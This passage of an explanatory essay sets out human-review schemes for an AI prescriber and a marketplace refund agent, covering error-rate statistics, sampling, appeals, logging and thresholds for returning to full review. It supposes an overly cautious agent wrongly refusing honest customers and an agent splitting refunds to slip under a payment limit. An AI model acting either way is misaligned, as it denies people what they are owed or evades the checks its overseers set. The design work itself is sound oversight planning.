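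Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions that a professional has already written. Suppose a state also let an AI issue new ones, again with review that shrinks in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review decisions after the AI makes them, and beyond that they check only a weekly sample.

Starting with approval makes sense because it protects patients when the least is known about the system. But a hundred cases are too few to establish that errors are rare. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, that upper limit would be about 0.6 percent. If one prescription in a thousand were dangerous, the first 500 would have a 61 percent chance of including none.

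Rules therefore need to set a limit on errors as well as numbers of patients. If physicians had to correct ten of the first 100 prescriptions, moving to later review on schedule would be hard to justify. A good rule would state in advance how many corrections are too many and what would send the system back to full approval, such as a change to the underlying model or a run of errors in the weekly sample.

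Doctronic's pilot is clearer than many about who is responsible for a mistake. Drug Topics (2026) reports that one of the company's physicians will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides independently, and that Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable. But a physician named on a prescription they never saw is in much the position Elish described, absorbing blame for a system they could not control. The company's liability is the more useful safeguard, because the company can change the software.

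### Designing review for a refund agent

Suppose an online marketplace has an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, including refunds, refusals and messages to customers. At three minutes each, reviewing every action would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random 2 percent would take 10 hours a day, but could not stop a bad payment before it left the account. The marketplace can require human approval for the few irreversible actions, review a sample of the others, and staff an appeals process. The figures in the table are for a marketplace where 3 percent of actions are irreversible and 60 people appeal each day.

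| Review | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before irreversible actions | 300 | 3 | 15 |
| Random 2% of the other actions | 194 | 3 | 9.7 |
| Appeals | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 554 | | 34.7 |
| Review of every action, without appeals | 10,000 | 3 | 500 |

The combined design takes about 7 percent as much time as full review. Its success depends on which actions the marketplace counts as irreversible. Large refunds, account closures and fraud reports clearly qualify. Taking money back from a seller may also qualify, because a small business might miss a payment of its own before it wins an appeal. The limit for large refunds should apply to the total for each case, since an agent could otherwise make several small payments that add up to a large one. The payment system, rather than the agent, should enforce the limit by holding the money until a reviewer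 approves the refund.

Random sampling covers everything else. Reviewers should trace each sampled action back to the start of its case, because a later step can look correct when it rests on an earlier mistake. For example, a refusal can be well argued but wrong because the agent misread the delivery record. Sampling will find common faults quickly but may miss rare ones for some time. A fault that affects five cases a day has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in that day's sample. The marketplace should therefore also check cases that look unusual, but leave them out of its error rate, which only a random sample can estimate fairly.

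Customers and sellers need notice of any decision against them, with the reason and a way to appeal. The reviewer should first read the appellant's explanation and the order record, write down a provisional decision, and only then see the agent's reasoning. This reduces the agent's influence on the reviewer but still lets the reviewer learn from it, for instance if the agent found a second delivery attempt that the reviewer overlooked. If the reviewer changes the provisional decision after reading the agent's reasoning, the log should record why.

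That log should identify the version of the agent, the rule and documents it relied on, and the person who approved the action. If nobody approved it, the log should name the manager who allowed the agent to act alone. It should also name the company that must correct mistakes. For customers and sellers, that should be the marketplace, even if another firm supplied the agent. The marketplace can recover its costs from the supplier later. It should keep the records for longer than the time allowed for appeals. Otherwise it will end up like the platforms that told Appeals Centre Europe they could not find the post behind a ban.

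Finally, the marketplace should set, before launch, an error rate above which full review returns. Suppose it chooses 2 percent. A daily check would cause too many false alarms. If the agent's true error rate were 1 percent, the day's sample of 194 actions would exceed the limit by chance about one day in eight. A week's sample of about 1,360 actions would exceed it less than once in a thousand weeks at a true rate of 1 percent, but about 98 percent of the time at 3 percent. A sudden, serious fault should still stop the agent at once.

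Wrongful refusals and wrongful refunds should have separate limits. With a single limit, a cautious agent could refuse many honest customers and still pass because it rarely granted a wrongful refund. If successful appeals alone exceed the limit, the marketplace doesn't need to wait for the sample.

Returning to full review would be hard because it would take 500 hours a day, and the marketplace employs people for only about 35 hours of review. Even if they stopped all other work, they could approve only about 690 of the 10,000 actions. The rest would have to wait unless the marketplace kept trained reviewers in reserve. It should include their wages when it calculates how much the agent saves.
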